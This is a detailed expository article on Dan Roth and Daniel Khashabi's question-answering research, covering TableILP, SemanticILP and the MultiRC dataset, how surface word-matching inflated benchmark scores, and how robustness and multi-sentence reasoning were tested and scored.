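# Dan Roth's Work on Question Answering and Multi-Sentence Reasoning

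## Why high scores did not show that systems could reason

Question answering is the part of natural language processing that deals with programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers mostly evaluate these programs with school-style tests. In multiple-choice question answering, the program picks one of a few answers to a question, using whatever text or facts its builders have supplied. In reading comprehension, it also gets a passage, and the answer has to come from that passage. Both kinds of test are easy to mark, but it is harder to determine what a high score means, and Dan Roth and his co-authors took up that problem.

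Roth is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and Chief AI Scientist at Oracle. Much of his research, including work published by 2004, casts language problems as integer linear programs (ILPs), which are optimisation problems with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables. Daniel Khashabi, who worked with him at the University of Illinois and then at Pennsylvania, was first author of the three papers that matter most here. *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2016) presented TableILP, which answers science questions by linking facts from tables. *Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2018) presented SemanticILP, which links pieces of analysed text instead. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi,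 Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) released MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset where answering each question requires more than one sentence of the passage.

An objection to the tests of the time motivates all three. A program could do well on those tests without combining any facts. It could use surface matching, which means choosing an answer because its words overlap with the question's words or often occur alongside them.

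### Two ways to answer without combining facts

New York State's fourth-grade Regents science exam once asked which month has the longest period of daylight in the state: June, March, December or September. Someone who hasn't memorized the answer can work it out. New York is in the northern hemisphere, the longest day of the year is the summer solstice, and the summer solstice falls in June in the northern hemisphere. None of these facts is enough on its own. If the question were about New Zealand, the same reasoning would give December.

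*Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, including Khashabi, 2016) used two solvers that skip this reasoning. The information retrieval (IR) solver joins the question to each answer option in turn and uses a search engine to look for the result in a large collection of sentences from web pages, textbooks and a study guide. For each option, the solver keeps the engine's score for the best-matching sentence, provided that sentence shares at least one content word with the question and one with the option. It then picks the option with the highest score. If a sentence in the collection mentions New York, long days and June together, the solver answers the daylight question correctly without using any information about hemispheres.

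The PMI solver doesn't need even one good sentence. It takes single words and short word sequences from the question and from each option, and measures how strongly they go together in 280 gigabytes of web text. The measure is pointwise mutual information. For a question phrase *x* and an option phrase *y*,

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often the two occur near each other and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each occurs at all. If the two phrases turn up together only as often as chance would have it, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The solver averages this value over all pairs and picks the option with the highest average. So "June" wins if it keeps closer company with "longest", "daylight" and "New York" than the other months do.

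These methods did surprisingly well. In the TableILP paper, Khashabi and colleagues ran all three systems on 129 Regents questions that the developers had kept hidden. IR scored 58.5%, PMI 60.7% and TableILP 61.5%, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. On a test of that size, two scores have to differ by about 9 points to be significantly different at the 95% level, so no one could have told from the exam scores alone which system combines facts.

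### The argument and the evidence for it

The MultiRC paper has the fullest version of the case against such tests. Laid out as steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Simple methods score well on the existing tests.
2. Scores drop sharply when someone alters the test slightly, in ways that leave the right answer unchanged and hardly trouble a human reader.
3. So a program can get a high score on these tests without understanding what it reads.
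4. So researchers who want to measure understanding should build tests on which matching words fails.

Khashabi and colleagues blamed the tests, writing that "the datasets do not actually require a deep understanding." The inference to step 3 is fair. A test requires an ability only if nothing that lacks the ability can pass, so a single program that passes without it is enough to show that the test does not require it. The high score shows that the program passes, and the drop after a trivial change is evidence that it lacks the ability. Step 4 is less certain, because even if every matching method tried so far fails a test, the test may still not require understanding.

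The paper's evidence comes mainly from other people's work. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) examined a dataset of over a million questions that DeepMind researchers had generated from news stories with bullet-point summaries. The researchers deleted one name from a bullet, and the program had to work out which person, place or organisation in the story filled the gap. Chen and colleagues wrote a conventional classifier with eight kinds of hand-made features, such as how often a name appears and whether the words next to it match the words next to the gap. It got 67.9% on the CNN questions, better than every neural network in DeepMind's original paper. Chen and colleagues also built a fairly simple neural network, which reached 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

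Then they read 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In 54 of them, a single sentence of the story matched or paraphrased the question. Another 19 could be answered from partial clues, such as a shared word. They judged 25 to be ambiguous, too hard for people, or spoiled by errors in the automatic processing. The remaining 2 required several sentences.

This is the strongest evidence because it concerns the questions themselves and doesn't depend on how any particular program behaves. But it covers only 100 questions from one machine-made dataset. A "simple" question also isn't quite the same as one that can be answered by matching words. The neural network's advantage over the classifier came largely from recognising paraphrases, where it got 39 of 41 questions right and the classifier got 32.

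In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems on altered paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Their method adds one misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. It changes the question by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and some other words for their opposites. It then combines the changed question with a fake answer of the right type to make a statement, which crowdworkers edit. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and one of the stronger models of the day switched its answer from the correct one, John Elway, to Jeff Dean.

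The average F1 score of sixteen published models, which gives partial credit when the predicted words overlap with the correct ones, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the scoring used the worst result over up to five versions of each question, so careless mistakes accumulated. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models scored between 30.4 and 56.0.

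The remaining evidence is much weaker than it looks. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) is a set of multiple-choice questions about short fictional stories, each labeled by whether it needs one sentence of the story or several. Khashabi and colleagues cite accuracies of about 83% on the single-sentence questions and 60% on the multi-sentence ones as a sign that the latter are harder for machines. These figures come from the simplest of three models in *Machine Comprehension with Discourse Relations* (Narasimhan and Barzilay, 2015). That model is designed to answer every question from a single sentence, so it naturally does worse on questions that need more than one. The figures also come from the smaller of MCTest's two test sets, which has 240 questions. On the larger set, the same model got 70.6% and 57.8%.

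In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) describe a system that mostly counts overlapping words, with some rules for pronouns and negation and a separate component that checks whether the story implies the answer. On the smaller MCTest test set, it correctly answered 78.8% of single-sentence questions and 70.3% of multi-sentence questions. Narasimhan and Barzilay's best multi-sentence result on that set was 65.2%, with a model they built specifically to connect sentences. So a method built largely on word overlap could often answer MCTest questions even when they needed several sentences.

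One possible explanation is that the labels were unreliable. Khashabi and colleagues had annotators check about 60 MCTest questions labeled as needing multiple sentences, and about half could be answered from one. Perhaps the word-counting system got its correct answers from that half, and the genuine multi-sentence questions are harder than any of these figures suggest, but the published scores don't show whether this is so.

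### Swapping out the wrong answers

Khashabi and Roth ran their own experiment on altered tests in the TableILP paper. They changed only the wrong answer options, in a way meant to make each question easier for a person. They searched Bing for the text of each of the 108 Regents questions they had used during development and collected the text snippets from the top 2,000 hits. They broke the snippets into words and short phrases, removed stop words (very common words such as "the") and anything already in the question, and ranked the rest by frequency. The 30 most frequent strings replaced the three wrong options across ten versions of each question, making 1,080 altered questions in all.

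In one version of the daylight question, the options were "eastern", "June", "history" and "years", and only "June" is a month. The procedure could accidentally produce a new option that was also correct, but this happened in only 3% of a random sample of questions.

The table gives the drops, with the scores on the hidden test alongside.

| Solver | Development questions, original (%) | Drop after the swap (points) | Relative drop (%) | Hidden test, original questions (%) |
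|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | 70.7 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 58.5 |
| PMI | 73.6 | 24.4 | 33.2 | 60.7 |
| TableILP | 85.0 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 61.5 |

The PMI solver's score fell from 73.6% to 49.2% when words like "March" were replaced with words like "history", which shows that it was not reasoning about daylight. The drop is not very surprising, because PMI gives high scores to words that often appear near the question's words, and the replacements are common in web pages about the question.

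The comparison with TableILP is much weaker evidence, because its builders designed the tables partly from these same development questions. The last column gives some idea of how much that helped. IR and PMI both score about 12 or 13 points higher on the development questions than on the hidden ones, so the development questions were probably just easier. TableILP scores 23.5 points higher, and the extra 11 points or so seem to come from having tables made to fit the questions. Three of its builders later tested it on a broader set of 1,304 fourth-grade questions. *Answering Complex Questions Using Open Information Extraction* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2017) reports that it scored 39.9%, against 52.0% for IR and 54.1% for PMI. That test used unaltered questions, so it leaves open how well TableILP would handle swapped options on questions that its tables weren't designed around.

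TableILP's smaller drop may also be due to its limited vocabulary. It can only choose an option that it can connect to something in its tables, and a few thousand rows of school science probably contain little about "history" or "eastern". A plain search solver restricted to the same rows would have the same advantage. Khashabi and colleagues had such a solver, which scored 51.2% on the hidden test, but they reported results on the swapped options only for IR, PMI and TableILP. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the robustness came from combining facts and how much from a small vocabulary. TableILP's drop was also only 3.3 points smaller than IR's, on variants of just 108 questions.

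*What's in an Explanation?* (Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2016) gives better evidence that TableILP's structure helped it answer questions. The study ran TableILP and a retrieval solver over the same enlarged set of tables. On 212 science questions, TableILP scored 54% and the retrieval solver 43%. Most of the gain was on questions that the researchers had classed as needing complex inference. On questions about causes, for instance, TableILP scored 60% against 40%, though it did worse on questions about processes, with 36% against 48%. The result supports TableILP's reasoning, but the study did not test its robustness, because none of the questions had been altered.

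TableILP's score also fell, by about an eighth, when the wrong answers became nearly nonsensical. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to its imperfect matching of answer types. If such a drop proves that a system lacks understanding, then TableILP lacks it too. The argument could count only large drops as proof, but Khashabi and colleagues don't say how large a drop would have to be.

Jia and Liang retrained one of their models on paragraphs that already contained misleading sentences, and its score on the altered SQuAD questions rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its score on the unaltered ones. They then used a different set of fake answers and put the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

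## Answering questions by searching for a chain of support

TableILP and SemanticILP answer questions in the same basic way. Each breaks the question, the answer options and the available knowledge into small pieces, which become the nodes of a graph. Two pieces that mean roughly the same thing can be linked, with a weight for how well they match. The system then looks for a support graph, a connected set of links that runs from the question through some of the knowledge to one answer option. An ILP solver finds the highest-scoring support graph among what are usually a great many, and the system chooses the answer option in that graph.

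TableILP stores its knowledge in tables, so a node is a word or phrase from the question, an answer option, a table cell or a column header. The link weights range from 0 to 1 and mostly come from WordNet, a database of English that lists synonyms and more general terms, so "tool" can match "instrument" and "dog" can match "animal".

### Turning the search into an integer program

Khashabi and colleagues gave every node *v* a variable *x*(*v*) and every possible link *e* a variable *y*(*e*). A variable is 1 if the support graph includes that node or link, and 0 if it doesn't. The solver chooses the values that maximise

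∑ *w*(*v*) *x*(*v*) + ∑ *w*(*e*) *y*(*e*)

where *w* is the weight of each node or link. Some weights are negative. Every table row in the graph costs 1 point, for instance, so a row is worth including only if it brings in links worth more than that.

The solver also has to obey constraints. If *r*ᵢⱼ stands for row *j* of table *i*, the cap on rows is

∑ⱼ *x*(*r*ᵢⱼ) ≤ 4 for every table *i*.

Each *x* is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the rows in use. Other constraints require exactly one answer option, allow at most four tables, and require at least two cells from any row that the graph uses. The graph can link cells in different tables only if a person has marked their columns as a sensible match. Under these rules, an option needs a permitted path through the tables to win, whereas plain word matching could choose it just for resembling the question.

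### From New York to June

The daylight question needs a fairly long chain of table rows. Khashabi and colleagues give (United States, Northern) and (North, Summer Solstice, June) as example rows. Two more rows, such as (New York State, United States) and (Summer Solstice, longest day), would complete the chain.

The table below compares this graph's score with that of a competing graph that ends in the row (North, Winter Solstice, December). The link weights are illustrative, but the penalties are the ones TableILP uses: 1 point per row and 0.1 for each link between tables, which the figures already include. The full objective has a few more terms, such as a small bonus for each question word used.

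| Link | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| "New York State" in the question to the cell "New York State" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "United States" to "United States" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Northern" to "North" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "longest period of daylight" to "longest day" | 0.6 | none |
| "Summer Solstice" to "Summer Solstice" | 0.9 | none |
| "month" in the question to the column header "Month" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Month cell to answer option | 1.0 | 1.0 |
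| Penalty for rows | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 1.6 |

December gets the same credit as June for being a month with an entry for the northern hemisphere, but December's row mentions the winter solstice, which has no link to the longest day. June's fourth row subtracts one point from its score and adds 1.5.

### What TableILP knew and how it scored

TableILP had 65 tables with about 5,000 rows, which its builders filled partly by hand. Another four tables held about 2,600 rows of subject-verb-object facts that a program extracted from science texts. For each question, the system kept the seven most relevant tables and 20 rows from each, and took about four seconds to answer.

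Some questions need only a lookup of a single row, such as one stating that a sense of smell helps a fox find food. Others need parallel evidence from several rows of the same table, such as the separate rows that list sleet, rain, snow and hail as precipitation. The daylight question needs chaining, where a cell in one table leads to a cell in another.

TableILP also uses relation matching for questions where word order matters. One question asks how to change water from a liquid to a solid. The rows (decrease temperature, liquid, solid) and (increase temperature, solid, liquid) contain the same two states, so they match the question equally well without relation matching. To distinguish them, TableILP has labels for how certain columns relate and phrases that express each relation. The phrase "a liquid to a solid" fits the pattern "X to a Y", which favours the row where liquid is the starting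 state.

On the hidden Regents questions, TableILP scored 61.5%. An earlier reasoning system based on Markov logic, which attaches weights to logical rules, scored 47.5%, and the search solver scored 51.2% when restricted to TableILP's tables. TableILP's leads over both are statistically significant. It led the ordinary IR and PMI solvers, which had far more text to draw on, by 3 points or less.

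TableILP made different mistakes from the IR and PMI solvers. It correctly answered 27 of the 50 questions that PMI got wrong. Combining all three solvers gave a score of 69.0%, which Khashabi and colleagues describe as a significant improvement over the individual solvers. The improvement is significant at the 95% level only against IR. The 7.5-point gain over TableILP alone is significant at the 90% level.

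Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of where the score came from:

| Version of TableILP | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61.5 |
| Without relation matching | 55.6 |
| Without the four automatically extracted tables | 52.3 |
| Limited to a single row | 51.0 |
| With simple word overlap instead of WordNet | 50.5 |

The single-row version of TableILP, which can't combine facts, did about as well as the search engine on the same tables, so TableILP's advantage over that search engine seems to depend on combining rows. But removing WordNet, which only helps the system recognise that two phrases mean similar things, lowered performance just as much.

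Solutions that combined rows also rarely chained them across tables. The average solution used 2.3 rows but only 1.3 tables. If every solution used at least one table, as the definition of a support graph requires, then at most about a third used two or more. The daylight question, which used four tables, shows what the method allows but is not typical.

Khot and colleagues provided further evidence with TupleInf, a simpler ILP solver that works on short extracted facts. It doesn't chain facts together, so each one has to connect the question directly to an answer option. It also needs none of TableILP's hand-written rules for joining tables. With TableILP's tables plus some extracted facts, TupleInf scored 61.4% on the Regents questions, practically the same as TableILP. The two solvers differ in other ways too, but chaining probably didn't contribute much to TableILP's exam score. On the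 broader set of 1,304 questions, when both had the same knowledge, TupleInf scored 47.5% and TableILP 42.1%.

ARC, a collection of school science questions introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), was a harder test. Its Challenge set contains only questions that both an IR solver and a PMI solver failed, which is where a reasoning system should be most useful. TableILP scored 27.0%, compared with 25.0% for guessing, partly because its tables covered too little of the material. This is still a weakness of the method, since someone would have had to build all the missing tables.

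### Replacing the tables with analysed text

SemanticILP was an attempt to avoid building tables. It works on raw text and uses semantic abstractions, which are structured analyses that existing language tools produce. These analyses show, for example, who did what to whom or which phrases refer to the same thing.

*Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions* illustrates this with football transfers. A passage mentions that the club PSG purchased Neymar this season, and the question asks whether Chelsea purchased Alvaro Morata, Neymar or Romelu Lukaku this season. If the passage contains the sentence "Chelsea purchased Morata", matching words is enough to find the answer. When Khashabi, Roth and their co-authors reworded that sentence as "Morata, the recent acquisition by Chelsea, will start for the team tomorrow", BiDAF, a strong neural reading model of the time, switched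 its answer to Neymar, presumably because his name appeared near "purchased" and "this season".

SemanticILP can reach Morata in a few steps:

1. An analysis of the verb in the question identifies Chelsea as the buyer and the missing name as the thing bought.
2. An analysis of the comma in the passage identifies Morata as the acquisition.
3. An analysis of the preposition "by" identifies Chelsea as the club that made the acquisition.
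4. A measure of word similarity links "purchase" to "acquisition".

Each analysis becomes a small graph, and the system can add weighted links between the graphs. A support graph here is a connected part of this larger graph that touches the question, the passage and exactly one answer option. It also has to use each analysis in a meaningful way. If it draws on an analysis of who did what to whom, for example, it must include the action and one participant, or two participants. Among all the support graphs *G* that qualify, the solver picks the one with the highest

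score(*G*) = ∑ *w*(*v*) + ∑ *w*(*e*) − ∑ *w*_c · **1**{*c* is violated}

where the first two sums cover the nodes and links in *G*. The last sum covers a list of preferences *c*. The bracketed term is 1 if the graph violates a preference and 0 otherwise, so each violation costs a fixed amount *w*_c. One preference is against drawing on too many sentences, and another is against attaching too many links to one part of the question. A table row fits the same scheme as a very simple kind of analysis, which makes TableILP roughly a special case.

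The software that produced the results ran five simpler solvers, each with a small selection of the analyses, instead of solving one joint problem over all of them. It combined the solvers' scores using weights learned from training questions. Khashabi and Roth's team did this because it was easier to implement, and saw no fundamental obstacle to a joint version. The Morata example uses both the comma analysis and the preposition analysis of the passage, and none of the five solvers has both. One of them might have found the answer by a shorter route, but none could have built the chain as described, so the results leave the "global reasoning" of the paper's title mostly untested.

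### SemanticILP's results

Science exam questions come without a passage, so SemanticILP made one from the eight best sentences that a search engine found. It beat every baseline on all four sets of science questions. The two AI2Public sets are larger and extend the Regents sets.

| Question set | Test questions | SemanticILP (%) | Best baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regents, 4th grade | 129 | 67.6 | 61.4 (TupleInf) |
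| AI2Public, 4th grade | 339 | 59.7 | 57.4 (BiDAF with extra training) |
| Regents, 8th grade | 144 | 66.0 | 64.2 (IR) |
| AI2Public, 8th grade | 282 | 55.9 | 52.8 (IR) |

The largest lead is 6.2 points, on a test where a lead had to be about 9 points to be significant in TableILP's evaluation. The leads on the bigger sets are 2.3 and 3.1 points, and the same standard would require roughly 5 or 6. Leading on all four sets is encouraging, but the sets overlap, so the results aren't independent.

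The other test was ProcessBank, a set of two-option questions about paragraphs on biological processes. SemanticILP scored 67.9% on the 109 test questions, and ProRead, a system made for this dataset and trained on hand-labelled biological events, scored 68.1%, a difference of less than one question. This is arguably SemanticILP's best result, because SemanticILP had no such labels. It also beat IR by 4.1 points, or about four or five questions.

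The team traced some errors to mistakes by the language tools. In other cases the tools had extracted the right information but the ILP failed to use it, or the sentence was too complex for any of the analyses. The system also missed meanings that a passage only implied. On the science exams, the search engine sometimes didn't find the necessary facts. The team gave no counts for these categories, so it isn't clear which problem mattered most.

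On 50 training questions, accuracy rose as the passage grew to around 12 to 15 sentences, then fell as longer passages brought in irrelevant material. The system also did poorly on questions that depend mainly on logic. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018) reports a score of 22.2% on 63 such questions from ARC's Challenge set, slightly below chance.

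### The bet on prebuilt language tools

SemanticILP used existing tools to analyze grammar and meaning, and expressed the reasoning as an ILP. The popular alternative was end-to-end learning, where a neural network learns everything it needs from a large set of questions and answers. Khashabi and Roth thought this would fail on science exams, because only hundreds or a few thousand training questions existed. Models trained on larger datasets such as SQuAD transferred badly. In his dissertation, *Reasoning-Driven Question-Answering for Natural Language Understanding*, which Roth supervised, Khashabi (2019) still recommended SemanticILP's approach, especially for "domains with limited training data".

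The same year, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) at the Allen Institute for AI, where several of Roth's co-authors worked, published results on the same family of exams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* described Aristo, a combination of eight solvers that scored 91.6% on 8th-grade questions without diagrams. Most of that score came from language models. On the 4th-grade exam, one solver built on RoBERTa, a network that had learned to predict missing words in huge amounts of text, scored 88.1%, while TupleInf, the ILP solver among the eight, scored 63.5%. The test had 109 questions rather than the earlier 129, but that difference doesn't explain a gap of nearly 25 points. On ARC's Challenge set, the two solvers scored 64.6% and 23.7% respectively.

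Other models outperformed Khashabi and Roth's approach, but the two were right that a few thousand science questions were too few to learn from scratch. The winning models also started from something prebuilt, but it had learned from raw text and needed no hand-designed analyses or constraints. Clark and colleagues were careful about interpreting the scores, writing that nobody had a precise enough notion of reasoning to determine how much of it Aristo did. When they added four wrong options chosen to confuse the RoBERTa model, its accuracy fell by over 40 points, and it was still about 10 points lower after retraining on such questions.

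The gap has grown since. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a fine-tuned language model with 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, gets about 79.6% on ARC's Challenge set. Among ILP solvers, *A Differentiable Integer Linear Programming Solver for Explanation-Based Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports about 43% for a version that can learn from data, compared with 40.2% for the best earlier ILP system. Among systems trained only on ARC, this solver also beat BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, which scored 35.1%, so some built-in structure may still help when there is so little training data.

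### How many steps noisy language allows

Roth also had a theoretical reason to doubt long chains. Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, a paper with Roth as last author, modelled language as a noisy copy of a hidden graph of *n* concepts. Each concept turns into λ words. Some true links go missing, and false ones appear, either because a text is wrong or because a word like "bat" has two meanings. The task is to look only at the words and decide whether two concepts have a path of *d* links between them or no path at all. With little noise and few links, a simple search works. But let *q* be the probability that two unrelated words seem to be connected. If

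*q* > *c* · log *n* / (λ*n*) and *d* > log *n*

for some constant *c*, no algorithm can solve the problem reliably. At that level of noise, false links create short paths between almost all pairs of words, so a real chain no longer stands out.

Khashabi and colleagues concluded that multi-step methods were "exceptionally unlikely to breach the few-hop barrier" and recommended richer representations that need fewer steps. The theorem is narrower than this conclusion. It assumes random errors and covers only whether a path exists, not what the links mean. It also applies to chains longer than log *n*, which is about eight links for the 2,855 film-related entities in the paper's simulation, while the systems of the time were already struggling after two or three.

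Later evidence is mixed. According to *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), language models that write out their reasoning can find and combine the relevant facts in long, noisy texts about as well as when they see only those facts, including on questions with three or four steps. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply as the number of steps grows, even in the most advanced models. But those steps include tasks such as the stages of a long multiplication, where ambiguous words are not the problem, so the drops don't confirm the 2019 explanation.

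## How MultiRC was built and scored

For MultiRC, Khashabi and colleagues collected their own questions, each meant to require at least two sentences of a passage. TableILP and SemanticILP had been tested on exams written by other people, where a single good sentence or table row was often enough to answer a question.

One of the passages summarises a film. Mary Murdock finds a bleeding man impaled on the bumper of her jeep, panics, and hits him with a golf club. The news later identifies a missing man as Timothy Emser, a kindergarten teacher. Mary's boyfriend Rick helps with the cover-up and is killed. Emser has survived, and a later sentence reads "He stalks Mary many ways." The question is who is stalking Mary, and the answer options are "Timothy", "Timothy's girlfriend", "The man she hit", "Rick", "Murdock" and "Her Boyfriend".

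"Timothy" and "The man she hit" are both correct. The sentence about stalking only has "he", so a reader has to go back to the sentence about Emser surviving, and then to the news report for the first name. To accept "The man she hit", the reader also has to realise that the man on the bumper is the missing teacher. A program that matches words could easily pick "Murdock", which appears right next to "Mary".

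### Three design choices

In MultiRC, any number of a question's answer options can be correct, so a program has to decide about each one separately. Khashabi and colleagues hoped that this would prevent guessing by elimination. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a program only has to find the option that looks best, even if none looks good.

The options still give some information about each other. CogComp's *MultiRC* page, which Roth's research group maintains, has another example, a question about what human children learn by playing games and sports. The question's eleven options include "They learn to follow rules and work together" and "only learns to follow rules". Anyone who accepts the first can reject the second without rereading the passage.

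Pujari and Goldwasser (2020), in *Using Natural Language Relations between Answer Choices for Machine Comprehension*, used one model to judge each option on its own and another to predict whether one option implies or contradicts another. An integer linear program then searches for a consistent set of judgements. This raised the share of questions with every option judged correctly from 18.15% to 21.62%. The gain was only about a third as large when the second model was trained on outside data alone. The rest came after further training on pairs of MultiRC options, so it may partly reflect the habits of the people who wrote those options.

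Correct options also don't have to be copied from the passage, as answers in SQuAD do. For example, the correct option "They learn to follow rules and work together" combines parts of two sentences. About 35% of correct options appear word for word in the passage, compared with 26% of incorrect ones. Given these figures and the average numbers of options, an option that appears word for word is correct about 55% of the time, compared with 47% for options in general, so looking for exact copies helps only a little.

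The passages come from seven kinds of text: 277 from fiction (including film plots and some of MCTest's children's stories), 153 from science textbooks, 121 from news, 92 from Wikipedia, 91 from articles on law and society, 72 from reports on the 9/11 attacks and 65 from articles on history and anthropology. Khashabi and colleagues used software to select passages of 6 to 18 sentences with several names, at least two linking words or phrases and at least three cases of coreference, where different expressions refer to the same thing. These rules favour passages whose sentences depend on each other.

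### Writing and checking the questions

The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The work had four steps:

1. **Write questions.** Five workers read each passage and wrote three to five questions each that no single sentence could answer. They also gave a correct answer and listed the sentences needed for it. The team dropped questions that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four.
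2. **Test single sentences.** Workers saw a question with just one of its listed sentences and judged whether they could answer it. At least three people judged each pair, and nobody saw two sentences from the same passage. A question failed if a majority found any one sentence sufficient.
3. **Write answer options.** Three workers wrote as many correct and incorrect options as they could think of, and the instructions asked for incorrect options that were hard to dismiss. The team then fixed small errors and removed duplicates.
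4. **Check quality.** Three more judgements per question covered errors in the text and which options were correct. The team reviewed the problems by hand.

MultiRC differs from earlier datasets mainly in its single-sentence test. Only 5,825 of the 9,872 questions passed, and about 41% failed even though the instructions had asked for questions that need several sentences. (A footnote in the paper gives 3,700 failures, about 350 fewer than these totals imply.) Writers for Richardson's MCTest were only encouraged to produce multi-sentence questions, which may be why about half of the supposedly multi-sentence ones that Khashabi and colleagues tested needed just one sentence.

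MCTest questions had more chances to fail than MultiRC questions. For MCTest, the team didn't know which sentences mattered, so workers judged each question against every sentence of its story. For MultiRC, workers saw only the sentences that the question's writer had listed, so a question could pass even if another sentence in the passage answered it.

In an early pilot, workers agreed with the team 98% of the time on answer options, but much less often on whether a question needed several sentences. The team then told workers not to rely on background knowledge and, if they thought a single sentence was enough, encouraged them to guess the answer. Khashabi and colleagues thought guessing made people notice when they only seemed to know the answer. They report that the results improved considerably, but give no agreement figure for the revised version.

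Even a perfect version of this test couldn't detect whether a model could exploit patterns in the answer options, because it measures what people can answer from one sentence before any options exist. It also applies to whole questions, while the scoring mostly applies to single options. In the example about children, one sentence states that games and sports can help them learn to follow rules. That sentence is practically enough to accept the option "to follow rules", even if answering the whole question requires other sentences.

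### What the dataset contains

The 871 passages average 14.3 sentences each. A question has an average of 5.44 answer options, of which 2.58 are correct, and answering it requires information from an average of 2.37 sentences, which are often not adjacent. About 28% of the questions are yes/no or true/false. Annotators also labelled the kinds of reasoning needed for a random sample of 60 multi-sentence questions, and a large fraction needed coreference, such as working out who "he" is in the stalking example.

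These numbers come from the full text of the paper. In the abstract on the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, Khashabi and colleagues report over 6,500 questions, over 1,000 passages and a human F1 score of 88.1%. In the paper's own abstract, they report about 6,000 questions, over 800 passages and a human score of 86.4%. The Anthology figures probably come from an earlier draft, because the paper's conclusion still gives human performance as "about 88%".

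More seriously, the released data includes questions that failed the single-sentence test. In *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), including Roth, count 5,131 training questions, 953 development questions and 3,788 test questions. These add up to 9,872, the total before the failed questions are removed. The training and development sets alone have 6,084 questions, but only 5,825 passed the test. At least 259 of the questions in those two sets must therefore have failed, or about 2,500 if the failures are spread evenly across the data. Researchers who use all of the released questions are partly testing systems on questions that people could answer from one sentence.

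### Three ways to score the answers

Since several options can be correct, MultiRC needs scores that give partial credit. Khashabi and colleagues use precision, the share of selected options that are correct, and recall, the share of correct options that the system selected. If *A*(*q*) is the set of correct options for question *q* and *S*(*q*) is the set the system selected,

precision(*q*) = |*A*(*q*) ∩ *S*(*q*)| / |*S*(*q*)|

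recall(*q*) = |*A*(*q*) ∩ *S*(*q*)| / |*A*(*q*)|

F1m is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged over all questions. The harmonic mean of *P* and *R* is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. F1a instead pools the options from all questions and calculates precision and recall once, so questions with many options count for more.

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the system judges every option correctly. The original paper doesn't use it, but *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language tests that includes MultiRC, reports it alongside F1a.

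Suppose a test has only two questions:

| | Correct options | Selected options | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, C | A, C, D | 2/3 | 1 |
| Question 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two questions | | | 5/6 | 1 |
| All options pooled | 3 in total | 4 in total, 3 of them correct | 3/4 | 1 |

F1m is 2 × 5/6 × 1 / (5/6 + 1), or about 0.91. F1a is 2 × 3/4 × 1 / (3/4 + 1), or about 0.86. EM is 0.5, because selecting D makes the whole of question 1 count as wrong. The same mistake lowers F1m by about 9 points and EM by 50, so MultiRC results are hard to interpret without knowing which score they use.

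### The first results

Khashabi and colleagues published these scores, in percent:

| | Test F1m | Test F1a | Development F1m | Development F1a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.1 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 43.8 |
| IR solver | 54.8 | 53.9 | 64.3 | 60.0 |
| Word-overlap regression | 66.7 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Humans | 84.3 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 83.8 |

Random selection means tossing a coin for each option. The IR solver works as it did on the science exams, except that it searches the sentences of MultiRC's passages and accepts every option that scores above a threshold. The team chose the threshold on the development set, which may partly explain why the solver does so much worse on the test set. The human baseline averages the decisions of four native English speakers.

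The regression is a simple statistical model trained on MultiRC. In the code released by Roth's research group, the Cognitive Computation Group, its inputs include word overlap, the lengths of the passage, question and option, every word in the option, and every pairing of a question word with an option word. If "yes" were correct more often than "no" after questions starting with "did", the regression could learn that. The regression, which is the best baseline in the table, could therefore use the kind of pattern that the single-sentence test could not detect, though nobody measured how much such patterns contributed to its score.

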